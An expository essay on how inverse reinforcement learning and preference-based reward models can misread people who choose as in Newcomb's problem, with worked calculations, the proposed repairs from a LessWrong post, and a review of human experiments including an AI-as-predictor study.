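# Inferring preferences from people who choose as if their choices were predicted

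## Inferring preferences from choices, and two ways of valuing an act

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what the person does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a numerical score over states and acts, and searches for behavior that earns a high total. IRL instead starts from a record of someone's acts and searches for a reward function that would account for them. Economists study a similar inference, called revealed preference. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention uses of IRL that range from engineering to the study of animal behavior. A closely related method uses human judgments, usually comparisons between two outputs, to train a reward model that scores an AI system's outputs.

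Both methods need an assumption about how wants turn into choices. The usual one is that people choose acts for their effects, which is often true. But people can also choose an act for what it reveals about their own character, what similar people will do, or what somebody has already predicted. They also sometimes commit themselves in advance. Newcomb's problem is a standard case in philosophy where choosing for effects and choosing for what the act reveals lead to different acts, and much of the vocabulary for such choices comes from it.

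### From a choice to a reward function

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates the inference with a person walking across a grid of squares that has a rug on it. The version here is simpler and uses made-up numbers. The states are the squares a person can stand on, and the acts are steps to a neighboring square. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each act. In this example, a step north always moves the person one square north. A policy is a rule for what the person does in every state. The observer cannot see the reward function.

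Suppose that each step costs 1 point, that the path over the rug takes four steps, and that the path around it takes six. For a person who has no feelings about the rug, the two paths are worth −4 and −6. For a person who would pay 5 points to keep the rug clean, they are worth −9 and −6. The person walks around. If people always chose perfectly, this one detour would rule out the first reward function. People make mistakes, though, so many IRL programs assume instead that the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of an option c rises exponentially with its value under the reward function r:

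P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ the person had. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. With β = 1, a person goes around the rug with probability 0.12 if they don't care about it and 0.95 if they do.

Read in this direction, the formula predicts choices from a reward function. To learn from a choice, the program holds the choice fixed and varies r. The same expression then works as a likelihood, a measure of how well each candidate reward function accounts for what the person did, and Bayes' rule turns it into a belief:

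P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

If the observer initially thought the two reward functions equally probable, the detour raises the probability that the person cares about the rug to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.12), or about 0.89. This result depends heavily on β. If β = 0.1, which describes a much more careless walker, the two likelihoods are 0.57 and 0.45, and the probability rises only to 0.56. Realistic problems have far too many candidate reward functions for the full calculation, so programs approximate it or search for the reward function with the highest likelihood.

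For sequential behavior, the usual version replaces r(c) in the exponent with Q*(s, a). Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, from taking act a in state s and choosing optimally from then on. The expectation weights possible next states by their probabilities under the transition function. An act's value therefore depends only on its immediate reward and the rewards expected to follow it.

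Skalse and Abate call any such link from reward function to conduct a behavioral model (some other papers say "planner"). They say most published algorithms assume that the person chooses perfectly, is Boltzmann-rational, or maximizes reward plus a bonus for more random behavior. IRL uses the behavioral model in reverse to infer the reward function from conduct, so it must treat whatever the model omits about how people choose as part of the reward function or as noise.

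### Reward models contain the same assumption

Reward models have this problem too, even though people state their preferences directly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment, and R₁ and R₂ are the totals over the two clips. Christiano and colleagues took the probability that a person prefers the first clip to be exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)), and trained the network to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible. This is the Boltzmann-rational formula with two options and β = 1. Statisticians know it as the Bradley-Terry model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the whole procedure as maximum-likelihood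 estimation of a logit choice model, which is widely used in economics. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people keep making some errors even when one clip is far better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the formula as the basis of the most common training objective for reward models, and Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the training of language models on human preferences as a form of IRL.

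A driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the inferred rewards depend on the formula. Each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1, and the goal earns 50. People who prefer the clip with the higher total should pick one drive, while people who prefer the clip that departs less from the best possible play should pick the other. A program given only people's choices will therefore infer different rewards under the two assumptions. The comparisons can't determine which assumption to use, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the training objective is incomplete until someone supplies one. The Bradley-Terry model also implies that preferences aren't circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, but Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that human preferences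 sometimes are.

### Two ways for the inference to fail

Misspecification is a mismatch between the learner's behavioral model and how the person really chooses. Suppose the walker wrongly believed that a rope closed off the rug. The detour then has nothing to do with keeping the rug clean, but a program that assumes the walker weighed both paths will still treat each detour as evidence that the walker cares about the rug. In the example above, one detour multiplies the odds in favor of "cares about the rug" by about 8, so ten detours, treated as independent, multiply them by about a billion. More data raises the program's confidence in a conclusion it had no good reason to draw. Some misspecification is unavoidable because, as Skalse and Abate observe, a complete account of how human preferences produce behavior would answer many of the main questions of psychology and decision science.

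A reward function is partially identifiable when several reward functions would produce the same behavior. This can happen even with a perfect behavioral model and unlimited data. The walker may go around to spare the rug or to pass the window, but if every detour passes the window, an observer can't tell which from the walks alone. Adding 10 points to every clip's total in the video experiment leaves every predicted comparison unchanged, which is why Christiano and colleagues had to fix the average reward by convention. The problem is as old as the field. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called it degeneracy, the existence of a large set of reward functions that all make the observed behavior optimal. A reward function that is zero everywhere belongs to that set, because it makes every policy optimal. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, like the extra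 10 points, but some is not. Theorems now describe its extent for each of the standard behavioral models.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who thought of it. A person faces two boxes. The sure box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already studied the person and forecast the choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The person knows all this, and also knows that the predictor is usually right and that nothing can now change what is in the boxes.

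| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

What the person should do depends on how one values an act. Evidential reasoning values an act by how good the world probably is, given that one performs it. Write u(a, s) for the worth of doing a when the state of the world is s. The evidential expected value is

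V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

where P(s | a) is the probability of the state given the act. Causal reasoning values an act by what it would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out several versions, and in a simple one, due to David Lewis, the states cover only matters that the act cannot influence, and each keeps the same probability whatever the person does:

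U(a) = Σ P(s) · u(a, s)

In Newcomb's problem the states are the two forecasts. Let the predictor be right 90% of the time, both about people who one-box and about people who two-box. The evidential values are then

V(one-boxing) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

and one-boxing wins easily. The causal calculation needs a probability p that the $1,000,000 is already in the opaque box. Whatever p is, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more. A person who thinks it equally likely that they will end up taking one box or two should put p at 0.5, and the causal values come to $500,000 and $501,000. Someone who is 70% sure of two-boxing should put p at 0.34, which gives $340,000 and $341,000. The predictor's accuracy affects both totals but never the gap between them.

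The predictor need not be anywhere near perfect for the two methods to disagree. With accuracy R, evidential reasoning favors one-boxing when

R × $1,000,000 > $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

which simplifies to R > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin is enough, because the prize in the opaque box is a thousand times the sum in the sure box. If it were only ten times as large, as in some versions, the threshold would still be just 0.55.

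For the evidential calculation, R has to reflect how likely each forecast is given the act, not how often the predictor is right overall. Suppose 95 people in 100 two-box and a predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone. It is right 95% of the time, but its forecast is the same whatever a person does, so the choice is no evidence about the opaque box. The chance of each forecast given the act must also hold for this particular person, given everything she knows. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, discusses a story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. Her fellow students scoff at one-boxing. She can work out before choosing that the opaque box is almost certainly empty, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it, and evidential reasoning then favors taking both boxes too.

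### The two arguments

The argument for two-boxing is that it dominates one-boxing, meaning that it is better in every possible state. If the $1,000,000 is there, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing yields $1,000 instead of nothing. The contents are settled, so the person can only choose whether to add $1,000 to them. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, support this argument by imagining someone who walks out with only the opaque box, unopened. A stranger then offers this person a thousand-dollar bill, which hardly anyone would turn down.

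Dominance can mislead, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who doesn't study because she reasons that the effort is wasted whether she is going to pass or fail. Her mistake is to treat the result as settled when studying would make her more likely to pass. Whether dominance applies also depends on how the table is drawn. Schmidtz and Wright redraw Newcomb's problem with the columns "predictor correct" and "predictor mistaken." One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither option is better in both columns. Defenders of two-boxing answer that the first table is the right one because the act doesn't influence which forecast the predictor made, but does help determine whether that forecast is correct.

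The argument for one-boxing is based on expected winnings. If many people face the 90% predictor, and all of them know the rules, those who one-box win $900,000 on average and those who two-box win $101,000. If the goal is to get more money, it seems odd to recommend the method whose followers reliably end up with less. Causal theorists reply that the situation rewards irrational people, and that the one-boxers were offered better boxes and could each have had another $1,000. One-boxers think this misses the point, because the sort of person who takes the extra $1,000 tends to find the other box empty.

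Philosophers remain divided. In their 2020 survey, 31% accepted or leaned toward one-boxing, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Neal defends two-boxing in every version that could be staged with present technology, but would one-box if the predictor ran an accurate simulation of the person's thoughts. Neal argues that the person deciding could not then tell whether they were the original or the simulation, and that a choice made inside the simulation would cause the predictor to fill the box. The dispute matters for IRL whichever side is right, because some people do one-box, and a learner that assumes causal reasoning must attribute the $1,000 they leave behind to something else.

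Self-signaling has the same structure but no predictor. A person may give to charity or keep to a diet partly because the act is welcome evidence of a character that the act did not create, much as one-boxing is welcome evidence that the box is already full. Precommitment resembles the stage before the prediction, when a person who develops a firm disposition to one-box can cause the predictor to put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box. That person must then follow through and leave the other $1,000, even though it is within reach.

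## How a learner that assumes causal reasoning misreads a one-boxer

In May 2018 the LessWrong user agilecaveman asked what an IRL program would learn from someone who takes only the opaque box. The post, *Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning*, imagines two agents that want money and face a nearly perfect predictor. One reasons causally and takes both boxes. The other takes only the opaque box because it follows the theory set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a rival to both causal and evidential reasoning. The program keeps every reward function that ranks the chosen act above the alternatives. It correctly infers that the two-boxer values money. Because the one-boxer left behind $1,000 it could have taken, the program infers that this agent would rather not have money.

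The post contains no algebra. The derivation below is an addition to it, and for simplicity the one-boxer in it reasons evidentially.

### The wrong sign

Let a person's reward be w times the money they receive in dollars. A positive w means that they like money, and a negative w means that they dislike it. By causal reasoning, two-boxing is worth 1,000w more than one-boxing, however likely the opaque box is to be full. A learner that assumes perfect choice therefore rules out every positive w as soon as it sees someone one-box. For a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1, and only these two options,

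P(one-boxing | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(1,000w))

The probability of one-boxing is 0.27 if w is 0.001 and 0.73 if w is −0.001. Each one-boxing choice therefore multiplies the odds that the person dislikes money by about 2.7. Ten such choices, treated as independent, multiply those odds by about 22,000.

Now suppose the learner assumes evidential reasoning instead, with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. One-boxing is then worth 900,000w and two-boxing 101,000w. One-boxing is almost certain if w is 0.001 and almost impossible if w is −0.001, so the learner needs to see the person one-box only once to conclude that they like money. The learner that assumes causal reasoning infers that the person gave up $1,000, while this learner infers that the person expected to be $799,000 better off.

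The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates many other departures from its formula. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner using it still recovers a reward function with the right optimal behavior if the person tries every act sometimes and the best acts most often. A habitual one-boxer fails this condition, because by causal standards they take the worse act most often.

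### Adding the option of doing nothing

The post next adds a third option, walking away with nothing. An agent that takes the opaque box instead presumably doesn't hate money, so this choice rules out a reward function that simply reverses the true one, but it doesn't let the learner recover the true one. In the notation above, preferring one-boxing to two-boxing requires w ≤ 0, and preferring it to walking away requires w ≥ 0, as long as the person thinks the box might be full. Only w = 0 meets both conditions, and a person with w = 0 is indifferent among the three acts.

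A learner that allows for mistakes reaches a similar conclusion. Suppose a person one-boxes every time, with β = 1 and a probability of 0.5 that the opaque box is full. The value of w that makes these choices most probable is about 0.000012, roughly 80 times smaller than 0.001. The sign is now right, but the learner infers that the person is nearly indifferent to $1,000 and predicts that they will take both boxes about half the time, which they never do.

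To fit the record better, the learner has to find another motive. Let d be a penalty for taking the sure box. Two-boxing then beats one-boxing by only 1,000w − d, so someone who likes money but would pay well over $1,000 to leave the sure box alone will keep one-boxing. This explanation fits perfectly, and further one-boxing will never count against it, but it leads to mistakes when a system acts on it. If a coin toss instead of a predictor decides whether to fill the opaque box, the choice is no longer evidence about the contents. Both kinds of reasoning then recommend taking both boxes, and the person would take them. A system acting for this person on the learned reward function would leave the sure box and give up the $1,000.

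### Where the learner's transition model comes from

According to the post, its result depends a little on which states the learner receives. The sign of w can depend entirely on which states those are. This claim is derived from the definitions and is not a published result.

The learner's designer can write down the transition function from knowing how the situation works, or the learner can estimate it from records of what followed each act. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives notation for the difference. P(e | a) is the probability of perceiving e given the act a. P(e | do(a)) is the probability of perceiving e if something outside the situation sets the act to a, so that the act is not evidence about what would normally have led to it. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor creates what the paper calls an "information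 link" between the act and the hidden contents, which P(e | a) includes and P(e | do(a)) leaves out.

Suppose the learner has records of many people who faced the 90% predictor, and each record shows two closed boxes, an act and a payment. Nine in ten one-boxers received $1,000,000, and one in ten two-boxers received $1,001,000. Under the transition function estimated from these records, one-boxing is worth 900,000w and two-boxing 101,000w, which are exactly the evidential values. The learner still assumes that people choose acts for their effects, but it gets the sign of w right because it treats the correlation between act and payment as an effect. If its designer had specified that the act can't change the contents, it would get the sign wrong however many records it had.

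In a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy similarly argues that a reinforcement learner that itself plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly will learn to one-box, because in its learned model taking one box makes the money appear.

The estimated model works only if the records omit whether the opaque box was full beforehand, though. If they include it, the learner will compare people who faced full boxes with one another, find that the two-boxers always got $1,000 more, and return to the causal answer.

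What the learner infers also depends on what the predictor forecasts. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study a version in which the predictor knows only how often a person one-boxes, and fills the opaque box with that probability. Suppose the opaque box holds 10 when full and the other box always holds 5. Someone who one-boxes 80% of the time gets 8 on average when they one-box and 13 when they two-box. They choose the lower-paying act four times in five, so a learner that estimates payoffs from their record alone will infer that they dislike money. Pooling records from different people restores the correlation between one-boxing and a full box. If half of them always one-box and half always two-box, the one-boxers average 10 and the two-boxers 5.

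Even with suitable records, a learner that uses the estimated model will misread other people instead. A causal reasoner who likes money takes both boxes, and because the learner expects one-boxing to pay $799,000 more, it will conclude that this person dislikes money.

| Learner's transition model | Sees an evidential reasoner take one box | Sees a causal reasoner take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
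| Specified causally | Infers dislike of money | Infers liking for money |
| Estimated from many people's outcomes | Infers liking for money | Infers dislike of money |

An evidential reasoner in Newcomb's problem acts just like a causal reasoner who believes the estimated transition function, so the learner's error is an instance of a wrong transition function. Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper shows that none of the standard behavioral models is robust to this kind of error. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate later confirmed that the standard models are not robust even to slight errors in the transition function, which they had supposed in 2022 would do little damage.

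A version of this problem arises with reward models, and it depends on what the human judge sees. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, analyzes an agent that picks acts to earn a high score from an overseer. Whether the agent one-boxes depends on its own way of reasoning if the overseer sees the payoff before scoring, and on the overseer's way of reasoning if the overseer sees only the act. The same should hold for people who rate outputs. A rater who sees payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,000 will prefer the first whatever they think of Newcomb's problem, but a rater who sees only the acts has to work out what each was worth.

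The wording of the question could also affect the ratings. Oesterheld points out that causal and evidential theorists agree about what to believe once someone has acted, and a two-boxer who has just asked for both boxes should expect to find only $1,000. A causal rater might therefore score one-boxing higher when asked how well things probably turned out, but two-boxing higher when asked which choice was right.

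### The proposed repairs

The post presents several possible fixes, all of them as doubtful. One is to average over many situations, which according to the post would work only if Newcomb's problems don't dominate. With the earlier numbers, one choice of $1,000 over nothing, made with no predictor around, raises the odds that the person likes money by a factor of 2.7, which exactly offsets one one-boxing. It takes ten choices of $100 over nothing to do the same, because each changes the log odds by a tenth as much. A learner that starts out 99% sure that a person likes money drops to 40% after seeing five one-boxings and nothing else.

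Averaging can therefore give w the right sign, but only if the learner has no other motive with which to explain the choices. If it can also posit a dislike of the sure box, it will infer from the ordinary choices that the person likes money, and then treat the one-boxing as strong evidence of the dislike. Ordinary choices to take a lone $1,000 box would be evidence against a general dislike of sure boxes, but not against a dislike of taking one when an opaque box is next to it. A reward function over states and acts can express this narrower dislike too.

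Another suggestion is to learn only from simple problems, where the act is no evidence about anything beyond its effects. Causal and evidential values are equal in these problems, so the learner needn't know which the person uses. But according to the post, human values are complicated, and simple choices may not reveal everything people value. Simple problems may also be hard to identify. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls a problem Newcomblike when the act provides evidence about the world beyond its causal effect. Whether the act does so depends on what the person believes, which an observer may not know.

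The learner could also try to infer the person's decision theory along with the reward function. According to the post, this is a hard problem that people rarely acknowledge, and assuming functional decision theory for everyone would misread everyone who doesn't follow it. A small calculation shows the difficulty and a partial solution. The learner starts with four equally probable hypotheses, which combine causal or evidential reasoning with a w of 0.001 or −0.001. Seeing the person one-box once raises the probability that they like money only to 0.63, because "causal and dislikes money" also predicts that choice fairly well. If the learner then sees the person take $1,000 over nothing ten times, the probability that they like money rises above 0.999, and the probability that they reason evidentially settles at 0.79. Seeing them one-box again would raise the probability of evidential reasoning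 further.

Together, the two kinds of choice can resolve an ambiguity that neither resolves alone, but only because the calculation assumes that w and the way of reasoning stay the same across both, and that there are just two ways to reason. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without such limits on how a person might choose, watching them in more environments doesn't resolve the ambiguity. The task is more tractable when researchers specify the alternative way of choosing in advance, as in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018). That paper finds that ordinary IRL can grossly mislead an analyst about someone whose choices come from two interacting systems, and it adapts an IRL algorithm to test for this kind of decision-making or to recover the person's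 goals.

Another repair discussed in the post is to have the program treat the choice as one about which kind of agent to be. Because a disposition to one-box can cause the forecast, being a one-boxer is worth 900,000w even by causal standards, and the learner infers a positive w. The post's objection is that this amounts to assuming functional decision theory. The repair has the same defect as the estimated transition model, because a two-boxer now appears to have chosen a disposition that costs $799,000. It also describes a decision that many people never made. The one-boxer in the post, for example, is deciding only whether to take a second box. But the repair correctly describes the choice of someone who did commit in advance to one-boxing.

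The last suggestion is to read the agent's internal evaluations. The post rejects this as circular because those evaluations are close to what the learner is trying to find out.

### Two replies

One reader replied that any wrong model of how people's wants lead to their actions will produce this kind of error, even without Newcomb's problem. For example, people habitually underestimate how long their projects will take. A learner that doesn't know this will see them repeatedly accept deadlines and then miss them, and will infer that they enjoy missing deadlines.

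This seems right, and it makes the one-boxer an ordinary case of misspecification. But someone who misses deadlines has a false belief about how long the work takes, which a designer can correct for by comparing forecasts with results. The one-boxer may have no false belief to correct for. They can know that the boxes' contents are already fixed, agree with the causal theorist about every probability in the problem, and still take one box.

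Published opinions differ widely on how many decisions resemble Newcomb's problem closely enough for this to matter. Soares (2014), in *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, holds that most problems people face in real life are of this type, and that perfect predictors only make the structure easy to see. Everitt, Leike and Hutter think similar problems are fairly common. Briggs, in *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, argues that realistic cases in which the decision rules disagree are rare, and Oesterheld expects that the differences between the rules won't matter in most situations.

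Soares and Briggs disagree partly about what to count. An act can be evidence about something it doesn't cause without changing what an evidential reasoner should do. If the predictor is right only 60% of the time, for example, evidential reasoning favors one-boxing only when the prize is more than five times the sure sum. Weak correlations with modest prizes may therefore be everywhere, as Soares says, and still rarely lead to different choices, as Briggs says. A learner that assumes causal reasoning goes wrong in even fewer cases, because it errs only when the two kinds of reasoning lead to different choices and the person follows the evidential one. How often that happens depends on how often people one-box, which is a question for experiments.

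## Experiments with Newcomb's problem

For decades, the few experiments on Newcomb's problem suggested that most people take one box. The usual reference is *Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992). People in earlier studies may have imagined that the predictor could see the future, so Shafir and Tversky replaced it with a fictitious computer program that forecast each person's choice from an existing database. Even so, 65% of their 40 participants took only the opaque box, according to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*. That paper also reports a 1974 reader poll in *Scientific American*, in which 74% of 652 respondents chose one box, and a 1979 experiment in which 17 of 19 participants did.

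Shafir and Tversky found a related pattern in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or compete. Each earns more by competing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both compete. Many participants competed when they knew the other player's move, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it. This violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that someone who would choose an act on learning that an event happened, and also on learning that it didn't, should choose it without knowing. But an evidential reasoner could behave this way, because cooperating is evidence that a similar person will cooperate too, but only while that person's move is unknown.

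Shafir and Tversky proposed a different explanation, quasi-magical thinking. People act as though they believed, for example, that their choice influences an earlier forecast, but they don't endorse that belief. Similarly, in the voter's illusion, people act as if their own vote made like-minded people vote. Shafir and Tversky also thought that people facing uncertainty often fail to work through each branch of a decision. Someone who hasn't worked out what each choice pays if the box is full and if it is empty may have no settled way of valuing acts.

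### How much depends on the wording

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two experiments of its own, with opposite results. Participants imagined a game show whose host offers them $1,000. A machine that has made two million predictions without an error has already put $1,000,000 in their bank account if it predicted they would refuse. Refusing corresponds to one-boxing. In the first experiment 84 of 99 people refused, but in the second 31 of 92 did.

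The researchers had changed three things. The second version explained that the machine gathers its information before the show, which makes it harder to suppose that the choice affects the prediction. It also asked comprehension questions about all four outcomes, whereas the first had asked only about the two in which the machine is right. Finally, it recruited participants from a different website. The paper attributes most of the difference in results to the comprehension questions, since Shafir and Tversky had also explained how their predictor worked and still found that most participants chose one box. This is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it because the researchers made all three changes at once. Each experiment also excluded about 71% of its recruits, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks, so neither figure is a good estimate for the general public.

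The same participants then imagined waking up unable to remember what they had chosen, and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. A textbook causal reasoner takes the $1,000 but would prefer to learn they had refused it, because then the $1,000,000 is almost certainly there. Of the 61 people in the second experiment who took the $1,000, 56 preferred to learn that they had taken it. An observer therefore can't assume that two-boxers reason like causal decision theorists, just as they can't assume that one-boxers reason evidentially.

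### An AI as the predictor

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments, four online studies with 1,305 people. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants knew that the contents were already fixed, but Naito and Shirado deliberately told them nothing about the AI's accuracy. No algorithm actually made predictions. In Study 1, for example, the "AI" forecast one-boxing for everyone. Control groups faced the same payoffs with a random device in place of the AI.

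| Share choosing the one-box option | Random device or no predictor | AI | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, real money | 26.0% | 41.0% | |
| Study 2, real money, no interaction first | 15.3% | 45.0% | |
| Study 2, real money, interaction first | 15.3% | 42.0% | |
| Study 3, imagined situations | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

The interaction in Study 2 was a conversation of eight exchanges with a chatbot instructed to make participants feel understood and predicted. In the control group, it was a series of trial draws. Neither made a significant difference, so the label "AI" alone seems to have been enough. Across Studies 1 and 2, the AI framing multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). This average combines rather different results, a doubling of the odds in Study 1 and about a fourfold increase in Study 2.

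Naito and Shirado put the cost at 10.7% to 42.9% of earnings. The range is wide because a one-boxer always gives up $1, which is a quarter of the $4 available when Box B is full but all that is available when it is empty.

Study 3 used everyday versions of the problem. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer a candidate a job, based on a prediction of whether the candidate will interview elsewhere. The candidate must now accept or decline an interview with another company. The other scenarios involved a free data coupon from a phone company and an application for freelance work. Predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI (odds ratio 1.67). This doesn't show that participants thought the experts were more accurate, because some said they would rather have a human decide, and one said they wouldn't want to work for a company that hired this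 way. Such preferences about the predictor affect the choice regardless of how accurate the person thinks it is.

In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's forecast after each one. For half of them the AI always forecast one-boxing, and their rate of one-boxing stayed level. For the other half it always forecast two-boxing, and their rate fell, but it was still 30.6% in the last round, twice the rate with a random device in Study 2. Naito and Shirado say the effect persists through five failed predictions in a row. This is slightly overstated, because the AI was wrong only in rounds when the person one-boxed, and people had only four rounds of feedback before their last choice. Still, some people evidently kept one-boxing after seeing the AI wrongly forecast that they would two-box.

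An AI that makes the same forecast whatever a person does provides no reason to one-box, even for an evidential reasoner. But participants couldn't easily discover that the forecasts were fixed. Someone in the first group who one-boxed every time saw only correct predictions, and never learned that the AI would have forecast one-boxing anyway. In the second group, people who switched to two-boxing made the AI more accurate. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, although its forecasts never changed.

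### Do the one-boxers reason evidentially?

Naito and Shirado interpret their results as a shift from causal toward evidential reasoning. With these payoffs, evidential reasoning favors one-boxing only if the AI's accuracy R satisfies

R × $3 > $1 + (1 − R) × $3

which means R > 2/3. In Study 2, after choosing but before learning the outcome, participants estimated how often in 100 fresh plays the AI would predict the choice they had just made. The average was 62.1% without the conversation and 62.9% with it, against about 50% for the random device. At 62%, the evidential value of one-boxing is $1.86 and that of two-boxing is $2.14. An evidential reasoner with the average belief who made no mistakes would take both boxes.

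But people sometimes choose the worse option, and one-boxing is a less costly mistake under evidential reasoning. The following calculation uses the published rates but is not in the paper. With a random device, one-boxing costs $1 under either causal or evidential reasoning, and 15.3% of people chose it. In the Boltzmann-rational model, this implies that β times the value of a dollar is about 1.71. For an evidential reasoner who puts the AI's accuracy at 62%, one-boxing costs only $0.28, and the model with the same 1.71 predicts that 38% of such people will one-box. The observed rates were 42% and 45%. An average belief below two-thirds is therefore much weaker evidence against the evidential interpretation than it first seems.

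Individuals' beliefs are harder to reconcile with it. On the same assumptions, someone who thinks the AI is right 50% of the time should one-box with probability 0.15, and someone who thinks it is right 80% of the time should do so with probability 0.80. One-boxers should therefore have rated the AI as much more accurate than two-boxers did. But the two groups gave similar answers, and the difference was not statistically significant with or without the conversation. A wide spread of beliefs around 62% would put many people above two-thirds, but those people should then be the ones who one-box, so the two groups' answers should still differ.

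The evidential interpretation could still fit some one-boxers whose estimates were below 2/3, because participants estimated the AI's accuracy only for the choice they had made. The calculation needs both a, the chance that the AI forecasts one-boxing if the person one-boxes, and b, the chance that it forecasts one-boxing if the person two-boxes. One-boxing is better when a − b is more than 1/3. The rule R > 2/3 assumes that the AI is equally accurate about both choices. A one-boxer who answered 62% gave a value for a but not for b. If this person also believed that the AI would recognize a two-boxer 75% of the time, b would be 0.25, and one-boxing would have the higher evidential value, $1.86 against $1.75.

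In Study 4, when the AI always forecast two-boxing, participants' estimates of its accuracy rose by about one point a round, judging by the published regression, even as fewer of them one-boxed. Both can happen because the AI's accuracy can differ between one-boxers and two-boxers. Participants who had switched to two-boxing were estimating how often the AI would forecast two-boxing, and it had done so every time.

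### Other reasons to leave the dollar

Participants explained their choices in different ways. One wrote that, assuming the AI was highly accurate, the only way to maximize the return was to "suppress my desire for security and commit fully to Box B." This is evidential reasoning, or very close to it. But of the six explanations from one-boxers that Naito and Shirado print as representative, three describe trying to do the opposite of what the AI expected. These participants guessed that the AI would expect them to play safe and take both boxes, so they took only Box B. If their guess was right, Box B was empty and they got nothing. Neither causal nor evidential reasoning supports one-boxing for someone confident that the AI has forecast two-boxing. These participants may have lost track of the payoffs, although everyone had passed a comprehension check, or they may have enjoyed trying to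 outwit a machine.

One-boxers also described themselves as more willing to take risks. Under causal reasoning, this willingness doesn't explain their choice, because leaving Box A behind lowers the payoff by $1 whether Box B is full or empty. It explains little under evidential reasoning either. If a person's utility is the amount of money raised to some power, a common way to represent attitudes to risk, one-boxing requires a predictor accuracy of at least about 65.6%, whatever the power. The association makes more sense if some people saw the choice as a safe $1 against a chance of $3, and overlooked that taking both boxes includes the same chance. Two of the six printed explanations from two-boxers also fit this reading, because they mention the guaranteed dollar, and none of the six mentions the possible $4.

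Ignorance about AI seems unlikely to explain one-boxing. One-boxers rated their own AI literacy higher than two-boxers rated theirs, and Naito and Shirado found no association between one-boxing and attitudes toward AI or beliefs about free will.

Their own account adds a second ingredient to belief in the AI, which they call internal coherence. This is a person's tendency to do what they anticipated doing. Someone who expects to take only Box B, thinks the AI foresaw this, and feels that the act must match the expectation has a reason to follow through. Their model treats each choice as a mixture of the two kinds of reasoning. With the payoffs filled in, it is

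P(one-boxing) = q · σ(τ · (6p − 4)) + (1 − q) · σ(−τ)

Here p is the accuracy the person reported. The advantage of one-boxing is 6p − 4 dollars by evidential reasoning and −1 dollar by causal reasoning. The number τ plays the role of β, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns an advantage into a probability. The weight q is the degree of internal coherence, and a higher q means more evidential reasoning.

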